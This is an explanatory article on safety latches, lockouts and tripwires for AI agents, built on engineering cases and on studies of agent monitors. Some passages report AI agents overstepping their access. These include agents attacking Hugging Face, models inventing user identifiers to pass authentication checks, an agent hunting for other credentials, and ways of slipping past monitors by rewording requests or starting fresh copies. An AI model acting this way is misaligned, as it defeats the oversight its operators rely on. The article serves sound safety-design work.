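# Irreversible safety latches and lockout in AI systems

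## What a safety latch does

A safety latch stops a machine or process when it detects a dangerous condition and keeps it stopped, even after the condition has passed, until something separate releases it. A household circuit breaker is a familiar example. When a faulty kettle draws more current than the wiring can safely carry, the breaker opens the circuit, and the circuit stays off until a person pushes the handle back. Engineers call the opening a trip and the push a reset.

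A thermostat also switches things off, and it can use the same kind of sensor as a circuit breaker. Many breakers and older thermostats contain a strip of two bonded metals that bends as it warms. The two devices differ in how they come back on. A thermostat turns the heating on again by itself when the room cools, which is safe because a warm room is no sign of trouble. A breaker trips because the circuit is overloaded, and opening it brings the current to zero at once, even though the faulty kettle is still plugged in. The drop in current is therefore no evidence that the fault has gone. The breaker has to stay open, because if it came back on whenever the current looked normal, it would feed the fault again and again until something caught fire.

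### The parts of a protective function

Any automatic protection, latched or not, has a sensor, decision logic that compares the sensor's measurement with a limit, an actuator and a rule for resetting. The actuator, such as a valve or a switch, moves the system towards a safe state, in which the hazard cannot develop. In a household breaker, one small assembly does nearly all of this. The bending of the strip is both the measurement and the decision, and a spring pulls the contacts apart. A refinery uses separate equipment for each part. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies have governed the stopping of dangerous machinery and now of AI, describes the industrial version as sensors, logic and shutdown valves that bring a plant to a defined safe state when a measured value crosses a threshold. Often, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards that state,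 so a failure in the protection tends to stop the plant.

### One trip in a simulated chemical plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated chemical plant operated by AI agents. The plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a heated reactor, then separates the liquids in a distillation column. Eight ordinary controllers hold temperatures, pressures and levels near their targets. Above them, agents built on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) do the work of a human shift operator. They read alarms and trends, rank the likely faults, and issue up to three commands at a time from a short menu, such as changing a target or starting a spare pump. The plant also has eleven interlocks, which are automatic protections separate from both the controllers and the agents. They override other commands when a measured value crosses a limit.

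Suppose the reactor's heater sticks at full output, which is one of the faults in the test set. The temperature climbs from its normal level of about 336 K (63 °C), even though the ordinary controller calls for less heat. The plant's alarm limits are set below the interlock limits, so the agents have a chance to act first. If the temperature reaches 348 K (75 °C), the interlock trips and commands the heating off and the emergency cooling on. The heater may not respond, because the simulator applies equipment faults after all commands, but the cooling runs on a separate circuit. When Vyas and Mercangöz left this fault in place with no agents acting, the temperature interlock tripped and the plant never went on to a full stop.

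The override stays on after the temperature falls back below 348 K. Releasing it takes a temperature below 345 K and an explicit reset request. The three-degree gap keeps the interlock from switching on and off repeatedly near its limit, and requiring a request keeps the plant from restarting automatically when the temperature drops. The agents can make the request, and so can a simulated shift operator, who asks every five minutes once the faults are over. The agents can request resets for only five of the eleven interlocks. The other six, including those for extreme reactor pressure and a column running dry, latch a shutdown of the whole plant and end the run.

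The agents cannot change the trip limits, suppress the interlocks' calculations or bypass their orders. The order of commands enforces this. A controller's request passes through the agents' adjustments, then through the interlocks, and only then to the equipment, so an active interlock overrides whatever an agent has asked for. The interlocks also have their own sensing, which takes the true pressure from the simulation. In one test fault, the pressure gauge reads 1.2 bar too low. A controller holding 3.0 bar on that gauge would let the true pressure drift towards 4.2 bar while the displays looked normal, but the first interlock trips at 4.00 bar. A real plant would need a second set of instruments for this, and those can fail too.

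A safe state can leave some equipment running. When that pressure interlock trips, it stops the heating and opens the hydrogen vent and blowdown valves, but it leaves the fresh feed running because the reaction absorbs heat and the incoming feed helps keep the reactor cool. Another interlock limits the feed to 40 per cent and stops the plant, but only at 4.35 bar.

The interlocks protected the plant whether or not the agents operated it well. With no agents at all, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With the better methods of checking commands before execution, three of the four language models reduced that to between five and eight. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops when its commands went unchecked and 15 when a second call to the same model judged them. Each combination ran only once, and the count includes some runs that ended for reasons other than a trip, such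 as a numerical breakdown of the simulator, so a difference of one or two stops means little.

On the benchmark's assumed prices, a plant stop costs $5,000 for the shutdown and $15,000 for the restart. When no agent stepped in, the faults cost roughly $399,000, of which the 18 stops accounted for $360,000. These prices are invented for a hypothetical plant, but people who run real plants also know that the cost of a stop gives whoever controls the reset a reason to use it early.

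### What an AI system is, and where to stop one

An AI model is a trained network that turns input into output, mostly text, and the output does nothing until a program acts on it. As Perez points out, a model asked to send an email only produces an instruction, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. "AI system" here means the model, the program that feeds it input and carries out its instructions, and whatever that program can reach. That reach usually includes tools such as a web browser or a command line, computers to run on, and credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open accounts and services). People call a system an agent when it plans and carries out long tasks with little human involvement. Some agents only propose actions for a person to approve, and a latch matters most for the others, which run continuously with only a human override as a check.

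One model can also run in many copies at once, and an agent can start other agents to do part of its work. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that had gone wrong. An AI system therefore has no single point where a latch could cut it off, the way a household breaker cuts the one wire that feeds a kettle.

An AI agent can be cut off at five main points. The company that runs the model can stop its computation by refusing to answer requests or, at the extreme, by withholding the processors. This ends new output, but the program keeps running and its earlier instructions have already been issued. The firm that deployed the agent, or its cloud provider, can end the session by shutting down the program and the machine it runs on, though someone can start the program again elsewhere. Whoever issued a credential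 can revoke it. The agent may keep running, but the credential no longer gives it access to anything. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposed legal architecture for agents, treats revocation as the legal form of a kill switch because it also invalidates every credential derived from the revoked one, including those held by sub-agents. A network block closes off a tool or the internet, but the program may retry or find another route. Cutting the power stops the local machines but may corrupt logs that investigators will want, and it doesn't affect messages the agent has already sent. Perez, who divides these points slightly differently and counts six, finds that control over them is split among model providers, deployers, cloud operators, chip makers or regulators, and electricity utilities, and that no one can halt the whole system.

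Some of these points hold better than others. A session that someone has closed is easy to reopen. Credentials offer something closer to the open breaker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a life cycle with four states, registered, active, suspended and retired, so that an operator can take away an agent's authority without deleting its identity or audit records. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), shows the same distinction in practice. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, restarting a sandbox brings new credentials and invalidates the old ones, and deleting a sandbox cuts off its supervisor so that a frozen agent cannot resume.

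All five places are usable because they lie outside the model. A model's written objection to its own shutdown has no effect unless a program executes it, and that program is conventional software that conventional measures will stop. Perez concludes that a stop has to rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. The simulated plant has this arrangement between its agents and its valves. Instructing the model to stop when told is no substitute, because the model might not comply.

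### What an off switch leaves open

Public authorities mostly ask for a shutdown switch. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it through a "stop" button or something similar. CIR Magazine (2026), in *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*, reported similar advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to organisations that deploy agents. In the US Congress, a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep a shutdown capability. But a switch is only the actuator of a protective function, which also needs a sensor, decision logic, a safe state and a reset. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve, or when operation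 may resume.

Someone or something has to set the switch. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. That hazard was in plain sight, and anyone was allowed to press the button. It is much harder to notice an agent drifting away from its task one reasonable-looking step at a time. A switch can also be triggered by the wrong person. In a case Perez recounts, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrator privileges.

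Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, a paper on testing AI agents safely, points out that a halted agent may already have delegated work to another agent, scheduled a task for later or launched a program that runs by itself. Stopping the agent can also trigger a program set to act when the agent's regular signal stops, so the shutdown has to disable any such program first. Lu proposes that the surrounding environment record everything each agent starts, so that a shutdown controller can cancel it all, and that a separate verifier then check for surviving processes and access. These measures cannot reverse effects outside the operator's control, such as data already sent to another company.

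The simulated plant is a poor guide to how fast a safety latch needs to be. The fastest plant stop there, after a pump failure, came about seven minutes after the fault began, and Vyas and Mercangöz froze the plant's clock while their agents worked out what to do. An agent with access to a brokerage account can sell a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Automatic actuators are fast enough for some of these cases. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports NVIDIA's statement that its Sentry hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds when the agent tries to leave its boundary. But a ruinous trade made with valid permission crosses no boundary, so what matters then is how long it takes to recognise that something is wrong.

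The switch also doesn't determine who may turn the system on again. As with the breaker, a quiet week in suspension is no evidence that the fault has gone, because a halted agent can't do anything alarming, just as a dead circuit can't carry current. Lu asks for a checked configuration before any restart, and for a review of whatever the agent will carry over, such as saved instructions or shared memory, which may hold the cause of the trouble. These are sensible things to check, but Lu's list doesn't set the standard they must meet. The plant's interlock uses a specific temperature, 345 K, but nobody has a comparable measurement for whether an agent that misused its access last week will do it again.

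## Latched, self-resetting and permanent stops

The smallest exact model of a latch is a machine with two states, running and locked. Inputs arrive one at a time: sensor readings, commands, the ticks of a clock, and one special input called a reset. If δ(s, x) stands for the state that follows state s when input x arrives, four rules define the latch:

- δ(running, trip) = locked
- δ(running, x) = running, for every other input x
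- δ(locked, reset) = running
- δ(locked, x) = locked, for every other input x

The last rule keeps the machine locked on "every other input", which includes a normal reading, a start command, a hundred quiet hours, and a message from a stopped agent explaining why it should carry on. Other kinds of stop differ only in what moves the machine from locked back to running.

| Kind of stop | What ends it | Example |
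|---|---|---|
| Self-resetting | A reading that shows the condition has cleared | A thermostat turning the heating back on |
| Timed | The end of a fixed period | A phone that refuses passcodes for five minutes after several wrong ones |
| Operator-reset | A deliberate act by the ordinary operator | A household breaker |
| Reset by a separate authority | A deliberate act by someone other than the operator | A regulator's grounding of an aircraft type |
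| Permanent | Nothing | A thermal fuse that melts once inside a hair dryer |

A timed stop is a self-resetting stop that ends on a clock instead of a sensor reading, without anyone having to act. A stop is a lockout when neither the controlled system nor its ordinary operator can end it. Grounding an aircraft type is therefore a lockout, but a tripped breaker is not, because its ordinary operator can reset it. Five of the interlocks in the simulated chemical plant are not lockouts either, because the AI agents running the plant can request the reset. These definitions don't settle who should control the reset, or whether an AI system should ever have a stop with no reset.

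A latch needs memory because its state depends on what happened earlier, while a plain cut-off only compares the present reading with one limit. If a power cut wipes that memory, the latch becomes a self-resetting stop that can be cleared by switching the power off and on. Starters for large electric motors prevent this by opening when the power fails and staying open when it returns, so a machine whose switch was left on doesn't start by itself. Similarly, a program that restarts after a crash has to read its locked state from storage or else start locked.

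Many latches, like the plant's temperature interlock, also allow a reset only under certain conditions. Without such a condition, an operator can reset the latch while the fault is still present. A breaker would just trip again, but the result can be far worse with a protective function that moves something every time it activates.

### Handing control to a backup

Some protective systems take over the controls instead of stopping the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that watches a primary controller, which may be a human pilot or a neural network too complicated to verify. When the machine nears danger, the monitor replaces that controller's commands with those of a simple backup. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet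 to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designer has to decide when the primary controller regains control after a takeover. Hobbs and colleagues call a design unlatched if control returns as soon as the danger condition ends, and latched if the backup stays in charge until a separate release condition holds. That condition may be a fixed time, a particular configuration, a human operator's decision after investigating the problem, or a computer reset under human supervision. This meaning of "latched" is broader than the two-state definition because a timer or a position can release the latch without human involvement. Their example of a temporary latch is Auto GCAS, which holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground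 and then releases control. Under the two-state definition, that is a self-resetting stop with its own release condition.

Unlatched designs can switch rapidly between controllers at the boundary, a well-known defect that engineers call chatter. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a wingman who must never come within 30 metres of the lead aircraft. The monitor might take over at 40 metres and steer away, while the wingman's autopilot, wrongly set, keeps trying to hold 35. The monitor then hands back control at 40.1 metres, the autopilot turns in again, and the monitor takes over again at 39.9. Chatter wears out actuators, interrupts other equipment, and in a car would feel like someone repeatedly stamping on the brake.

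The usual fix is hysteresis, which sets the release threshold apart from the trip threshold. If the monitor takes over at 40 metres but hands control back only at 60, each cycle lasts as long as the flight out and back. The three-degree gap in the plant's temperature interlock works the same way. Another fix avoids switching altogether by always choosing the safe command closest to the primary controller's command. Neither fix corrects the autopilot's setting, so with hysteresis the wingman still comes back, only less often. An operator-reset latch would keep the backup flying until someone had looked at the autopilot.

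Whether that matters depends on what a repeated activation does. Each Auto GCAS recovery ends with the aircraft clear of the ground, and a second recovery a minute later is no worse than the first. Returning control early therefore does little harm, while keeping it longer is a problem because a fighter pilot needs the aircraft back. The balance changes when the effects of each activation add up.

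### The Boeing 737 MAX

They added up in the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines are larger than its predecessor's and sit higher and farther forward. In some rare manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall, they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing compensated with flight software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) rose above a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the original and revised designs.

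In the original design, one faulty angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could counter it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But the software reset each time a pilot released a trim switch, and if the sensor still read high, MCAS issued another nose-down command five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser further, whatever its position. At low speed, one command could move it 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. After several commands, the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157.

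In terms of the two-state machine, MCAS did stop after each activation, and the fault lay in the reset. MCAS reset when pilots released a trim switch, which they do routinely, and most often when the nose keeps dropping. The software also accepted this reset while the sensor still reported the condition that had triggered MCAS. The cockpit did have a proper latch, a pair of cutout switches that disconnect the trim motor. On the flight just before the Lion Air accident, the same aircraft had the same kind of false readings, and the crew used those switches and landed at their planned destination. The FAA at first took this as evidence that an average crew could handle the problem. It later required that safe flight not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure.

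The FAA's account of the redesigned MCAS describes several stops with different release rules. MCAS now gets one activation for each episode of high angle of attack, with a limit of 2.5 degrees for the whole episode. The trim switches pause it but no longer reset it. It becomes available again only when the angle has fallen sufficiently below the threshold, so this part is a self-resetting stop with hysteresis. Because MCAS may activate again later in the same flight, the summary people often give, that it "can now activate only once", is slightly inaccurate.

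The new software compares the readings from the left and right sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight, together with the wider speed-trim function that MCAS belongs to. A warning light stays on and the computer records a maintenance item. The crew can press a button to clear the general caution signal, but this doesn't restore MCAS. The same thing happens if the stabiliser moves too far from where it stood when MCAS first activated. The computer updates that reference position after one minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight below the threshold.

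These rules differ because a high angle of attack is a real flight condition, which ends when the aircraft levels out. A disagreement means that at least one sensor is wrong, and two readings aren't enough to identify which. If the readings later agreed, that would be poor evidence that the faulty sensor had recovered. When the electronics detect a broken sensor circuit, however, the good sensor is known, and MCAS continues using it.

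### Violations that nothing can undo

The return of a normal reading can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the hazard. For one class of rules, though, nothing that happens later can count at all, and the reason is mathematical. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states σ, and a property P as the set of runs that satisfy it. P is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair the damage:

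if σ violates P, then there is a step i such that, for every continuation β, the run σᵢβ violates P,

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. "Never email customer data outside the company" is a safety property. If an agent sends the data at step 212, every possible future contains step 212. Deleting the sent message, apologising and behaving perfectly for a year are all continuations β, and the formula quantifies over every one of them.

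Liveness properties, by contrast, require something good to happen eventually. For example, "every customer gets an answer" is a liveness property. However long a customer has waited, an answer may still come, so no finite part of a run can show that the property has been violated. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Any requirement on an AI agent can therefore be split into a part that the agent can irreparably violate and a part that it can only postpone.

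Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, turned this into a theory of monitors that watch a program and end its run when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor bases its decisions only on the steps so far, so it can enforce only safety properties. Schneider specifies these rules with security automata. One example has two states and enforces the rule "send no messages after reading a file". The automaton starts in a state that permits everything and moves to the second state when the program reads a file. The second state doesn't permit sending, so the monitor ends the run if the program then tries to send. No transition leads back to the first state, so the automaton latches a single permission while the program is still running normally.

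Stopping a program enforces a rule only if inactivity can't break that rule. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait more than a given number of seconds for a shared resource. This is a safety property because the violation happens at an exact moment, when the wait passes the limit. But stopping the program can't prevent the violation, because the clock keeps running. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, stopping the program does enforce it. An AI agent that answers emergency calls works against a real clock, so a latch that silences it can cause the violation it was meant to prevent.

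### A final verdict without a final stop

A stop need not be permanent just because a violation is. Schneider's monitor acts before the forbidden step takes effect, so the run up to that point has broken no rule. The irreversible violation is in a sequence that the program proposed but never completed. Schneider admits that ending the run "might seem draconian" and considers telling the program about the refusal so that it can try something else. For many rules that works just as well. Schneider chose termination for generality, because some safety properties reach a point where every further step would break them.

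Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes a milder alternative to stopping agents that use tools such as email and payments. A gate checks each proposed action before it happens and replaces a forbidden one with an action that has no effect, and the agent carries on. The theory still treats violations as final, because its automata cannot leave a bad state, but the gate keeps the agent from entering one, so on this account the agent never has to stop. Ray proves that, given perfect information about whether an action breaks the rule, such a gate enforces exactly the safety properties that its memory can represent.

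Agent builders mostly work this way. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) describes the common approach as blocking the offending action and making the agent revise its plan. When a model proposes a forbidden tool call, the method in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) prompts it again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the method issues a call that only passes an error to the next round.

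Ray's guarantee depends on perfect information, and for a rule like "no personal data to unapproved recipients" the gate has to rely on a fallible judge. Suppose the judge misses 2 per cent of violations and its misses are independent. An agent that makes 50 forbidden attempts has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Locking the agent after the third refusal cuts that chance to about 6 per cent, and locking it after the first cuts it to 2 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, and a capable agent that rewords its request after each refusal may get through more often than these figures suggest. Ray warns that figures from an agent running without a gate needn't predict its behaviour with one, because blocking changes what the agent proposes next.

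*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports measurements on a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which models made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and found other unsafe routes after the direct one was closed. The case for locking an agent after a refused action is therefore that the attempt suggests the agent may try another unsafe one. This judgement about the agent can be wrong, because a mistyped account number also produces a refusal.

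A permanent stop can also follow a condition that can be repaired. In the simulated plant, a dry distillation column ends the run even though the column could be refilled. Designers of a latch therefore have to decide separately how reversible the harm is and how long the stop should last.

### A fresh copy of a stopped agent

A latch locks one particular thing, and with software it is easy to lock the wrong thing. Suppose a company tells an agent to free up storage space. The agent proposes to delete the backups, is refused, and tries again through a different tool. The monitor ends the session and locks it permanently. The scheduling program then finds the task unfinished and starts a new copy of the agent with the same model, instructions and credentials. Nobody has reset the latch, but the backups are in as much danger as before.

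Schneider's theory has the same gap. Starting a new program creates a new automaton in its initial state, with no memory of what earlier programs did. Under the rule about files and messages, one agent could read a confidential file and leave a summary in the shared notes. Its replacement, which has never opened the file, could then email the summary, and neither run would break the rule. Schneider allows the monitored target to be anything from a single object to an entire system, so a designer can close the gap, but only by choosing to treat the whole sequence of copies as one target. Perez makes a similar point about legal stops, which may halt an activity in one place while it continues elsewhere.

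Whether the replacement is acceptable depends on where the fault was. If the fault came from hidden instructions on a web page the first agent read, a copy that starts without that page is a sensible repair, provided the notes it inherits are clean. If the storage target was impossible to meet without deleting something valuable, the next copy is likely to try the same deletion. If the model itself has the tendency, so does every copy, including those working for other customers. The latch has to cover whatever contains the fault, which may be unknown when the latch trips.

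Existing agent frameworks differ in which stops can be reversed. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a hardened version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. An operator can pause and resume an agent's session, but a stopped session stays stopped permanently. One command can stop every session at once. The agent's code checks for a stop between actions, so a stop takes effect only at the next check. Metere preferred this to killing the program outright, which can leave shared data half changed. Stops apply only to existing sessions, so a new session starts ready to run.

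*Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) attaches the halt to the task instead. Its framework runs on a commercial platform for managing chains of shops. When a proposed action scores above a risk threshold, the system stores the task in a "pending approval" state, which lasts through restarts until a person confirms. In Metere's vocabulary this is only a pause, since a person can release it, whereas a stop in *enclawed* is final. But the pause holds better than that stop when a replacement agent is assigned to the same stored task. A scheduler can still get around it by entering the work again as a new task.

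Pan and Hou also latch the level of review. A task can move up from light to full review while it runs, but the agent doing the work can't move it back down. Only the coordinating agent, which is also an AI system, can do that, once it has resolved the risk.

Revoking a key does slightly more than stopping one copy of a program, because it stops every program that uses the key, including other copies. The protection ends when a replacement receives its own key, which happens routinely in a system like OpenShell, where a restarted sandbox gets new credentials.

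A stop can also apply to a model version, which ends all its sessions at once. Perez recounts that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with added classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5. On June 12 the US government, citing a demonstrated way around Fable 5's safeguards, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. If the order had named only Fable 5, the same underlying model would have kept running as Mythos 5.

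Access returned in stages, ending with a worldwide release of Fable 5 on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The three-week shutdown did not itself fix the safeguards, and Anthropic restored the same model with the classifier added. Anthropic had objected that other public models offered comparable capability. If that was right, a user intent on misuse could have switched to one of them during the shutdown, and locking one version couldn't have prevented that.

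Aviation regulators have also had to decide how widely a stop should apply. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a revised emergency procedure and left the 737 MAX flying. Three days after the Ethiopian crash, citing evidence that linked the two crashes, it grounded every 737 MAX under its authority. It lifted the order twenty months later. Grounding a single aircraft would have made little sense when all of them carried the same software. Copies of an AI model are even more alike, which is a strong argument for locking the whole version when the fault may lie in the model.

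A regulator can ground an aircraft type because it knows which aircraft are of that type. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it in its own systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, nobody knew whose agents they were, so nobody outside OpenAI could have asked for a lock on the agents themselves.

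## Tripwires: what should set the latch

A latch on OpenAI's agents could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face before anyone had traced it, but only if someone had decided beforehand which condition, or tripwire, should set the latch. In the simulated chemical plant, the tripwire was a reactor temperature of 348 K. Choosing one for an AI system is harder because most of the things people fear from AI can't be measured as directly as temperature.

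The term "tripwire" goes back to philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on how people might keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Bostrom lists tripwires among the ways to limit what such a machine can do, and defines them as mechanisms that automatically detect and react to a breach of containment or an attempt at one. *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace's reading guide to the chapter, adds that the tests should run without the system's knowledge and may look at its behaviour, abilities or content. "Honey pots" can tempt a badly behaved system into revealing itself. *Tripwire*, an entry on the AI risk forum LessWrong, also applies the word to the whole mechanism, including both the detector and the shutdown. Using the word only for the condition is more useful to a designer, because one condition can set off a latch, a self-resetting stop or just a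 message to whoever is on call.

### What can trip a latch

Ordinary software can check some conditions exactly. The simplest is a numerical limit on money spent, messages sent or actions refused. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a limit in a coding agent. In auto mode, an AI classifier checks the agent's riskier actions before they run and allows or blocks them. After a block, the agent gets the reason and may try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the program stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

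A single attempt at a forbidden action is enough to set the latch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action done has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule is only a gate, because the agent carries on with its work after being blocked. It would become a tripwire if the attempt also locked the agent.

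A decoy is something no legitimate task needs, such as a password to an account that does nothing. Bostrom's honey pots are decoys, and security teams plant similar ones in company networks to catch human intruders. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent ran into a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. A planted credential would have exposed the agent as soon as it tried to log in. Legitimate work almost never touches a decoy, so false trips are rare. Tripping on use is better than tripping on reading, because an agent listing every file in a folder may come across a decoy innocently. A decoy won't catch an agent that causes harm with the access it already has.

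A missing signal can also be a tripwire. Hobbs and colleagues describe checks for missing "heartbeats", the regular messages that show a component is still running. The response should depend on whether stopping is safe. The F-16's Auto GCAS must not begin a recovery when a subsystem it relies on has failed, because with bad navigation data it might roll upside down and pull into the ground. An idle coding agent endangers nobody, so missing heartbeats are a good reason to lock it. The same idea can be applied to credentials by having permissions expire when the heartbeats stop.

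Other tripwires depend on a judgement. A classifier may estimate whether something is wrong from an agent's actions, its written reasoning or the numerical activity inside the network. OpenAI runs a monitor of this kind on the coding agents its staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor is built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews tool use and reasoning, grades suspicious cases by severity and alerts people who can investigate.

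The slowest tripwires rely on an organisation to act. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses "tripwire capabilities" for abilities that could pose catastrophic risks and would therefore call for strong, possibly costly safeguards. Most of those proposed by then came from AI companies' own policies, with little explanation of how the companies had chosen them. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, gives the example of a system that can substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks. Such a threshold has a sensor, usually a set of tests, but no actuator, so somebody has to read the results and decide to hold the model back.

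### The price of a false trip

Every monitor sometimes raises an alarm over nothing. With a self-resetting stop, that costs a pause. With a latch, it costs all the work the system would have done before someone reset it. Suppose a monitor gives a false alarm once in every thousand checks, and an agent goes through 1,000 checks a day. The chance of a day without a false alarm is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37 per cent. There is therefore a 63 per cent chance that a false alarm has locked the agent by evening. For a false-trip rate p and n independent checks,

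chance of a false lock = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To bring the daily chance of a false lock down to 1 per cent, the monitor could raise a false alarm only about once in 100,000 checks. Checking less often also lowers the chance. At the original error rate, with only 100 checks a day, it is just under 10 per cent.

These figures leave out that people look for a way to turn the latch off after the third or fourth false lock. Air forces learned this from ground-collision warning systems. In 1998, after a decade of work on such systems, flying an airworthy aircraft into the ground was still the US Air Force's leading cause of aircraft loss. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, attributed this mainly to the number of nuisance warnings, which pilots quickly learned to ignore.

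### How engineers tuned the F-16's system

Auto GCAS takes the controls instead of warning the pilot, so its designers had to know when a pilot would resent that. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up hard when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated their anxiety and whether they had pulled up too early or too late. The engineers measured when each pilot pulled up as "time available", the time left before the last instant at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. Earlier systems had used height, which is a poor guide because a steep, fast dive takes far more height to recover from than a shallow one.

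The resulting criterion was 1.5 seconds. If the automatic recovery starts with less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the system doesn't interfere with what the pilot meant to do. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the designers set it to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remaining. This margin is possible because the computer can calculate the last safe moment to recover and a modern fighter can wait almost until then.

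Even a brief interruption matters to pilots. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's untested opinion that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision in prospect, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did most to earn their trust. The designers had ranked their aims in this order: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. This order makes sense for a safety device that pilots can switch off. Hobbs and colleagues note that lift doors justify the opposite balance, because failing to detect a person is far worse than reopening the door unnecessarily.

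Auto GCAS returns control within seconds, whereas a latch that needs a human reset after each false alarm gives its users more reason to remove it. Users of coding agents already behave like the pilots. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had bypassed its permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

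An agent's closest equivalent to the last safe moment is the point just before an action that nobody can undo. Auto mode is built roughly this way. Reading a file needs no check, and neither does editing one inside the project, because version control keeps the earlier copy. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to the classifier. This keeps n small in the formula above, but the classifier can't stop a harmful action that skips the check. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test of auto mode, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because some of the actions never reached the classifier.

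### How often AI monitors are wrong

Anthropic's own figures for auto mode show that adding a second check reduced false alarms but let more real violations through. A fast filter looks at each action first and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower check, in which the model reasons before answering. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and the slower check cut that to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, the full system missed 5.7 per cent.

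A false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent is good for a classifier but far too high for a latch that trips on a single block, because it gives a 98 per cent chance of a false lock over 1,000 checks. Dangerous actions are also rare, so nearly every trip would be false. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a million actions contain 100 dangerous ones. The classifier would block 83 of those and about 4,000 harmless ones, which is about 48 false trips for every real one.

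To limit false stops, Anthropic lets the agent continue after a block and stops it only when blocks accumulate. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would almost never happen at a rate of 0.4 per cent. They aren't quite independent, because an agent may well try a similar command after a harmless one is refused. If each retry after a false block has a one in ten chance of being falsely blocked too, the daily chance of a false stop is about 4 per cent. If the chance is one in two, the daily figure returns to 63 per cent. Anthropic reports that the agent usually needs only one retry after a false block, which suggests that the real chance of another is nearer one in ten than one in two.

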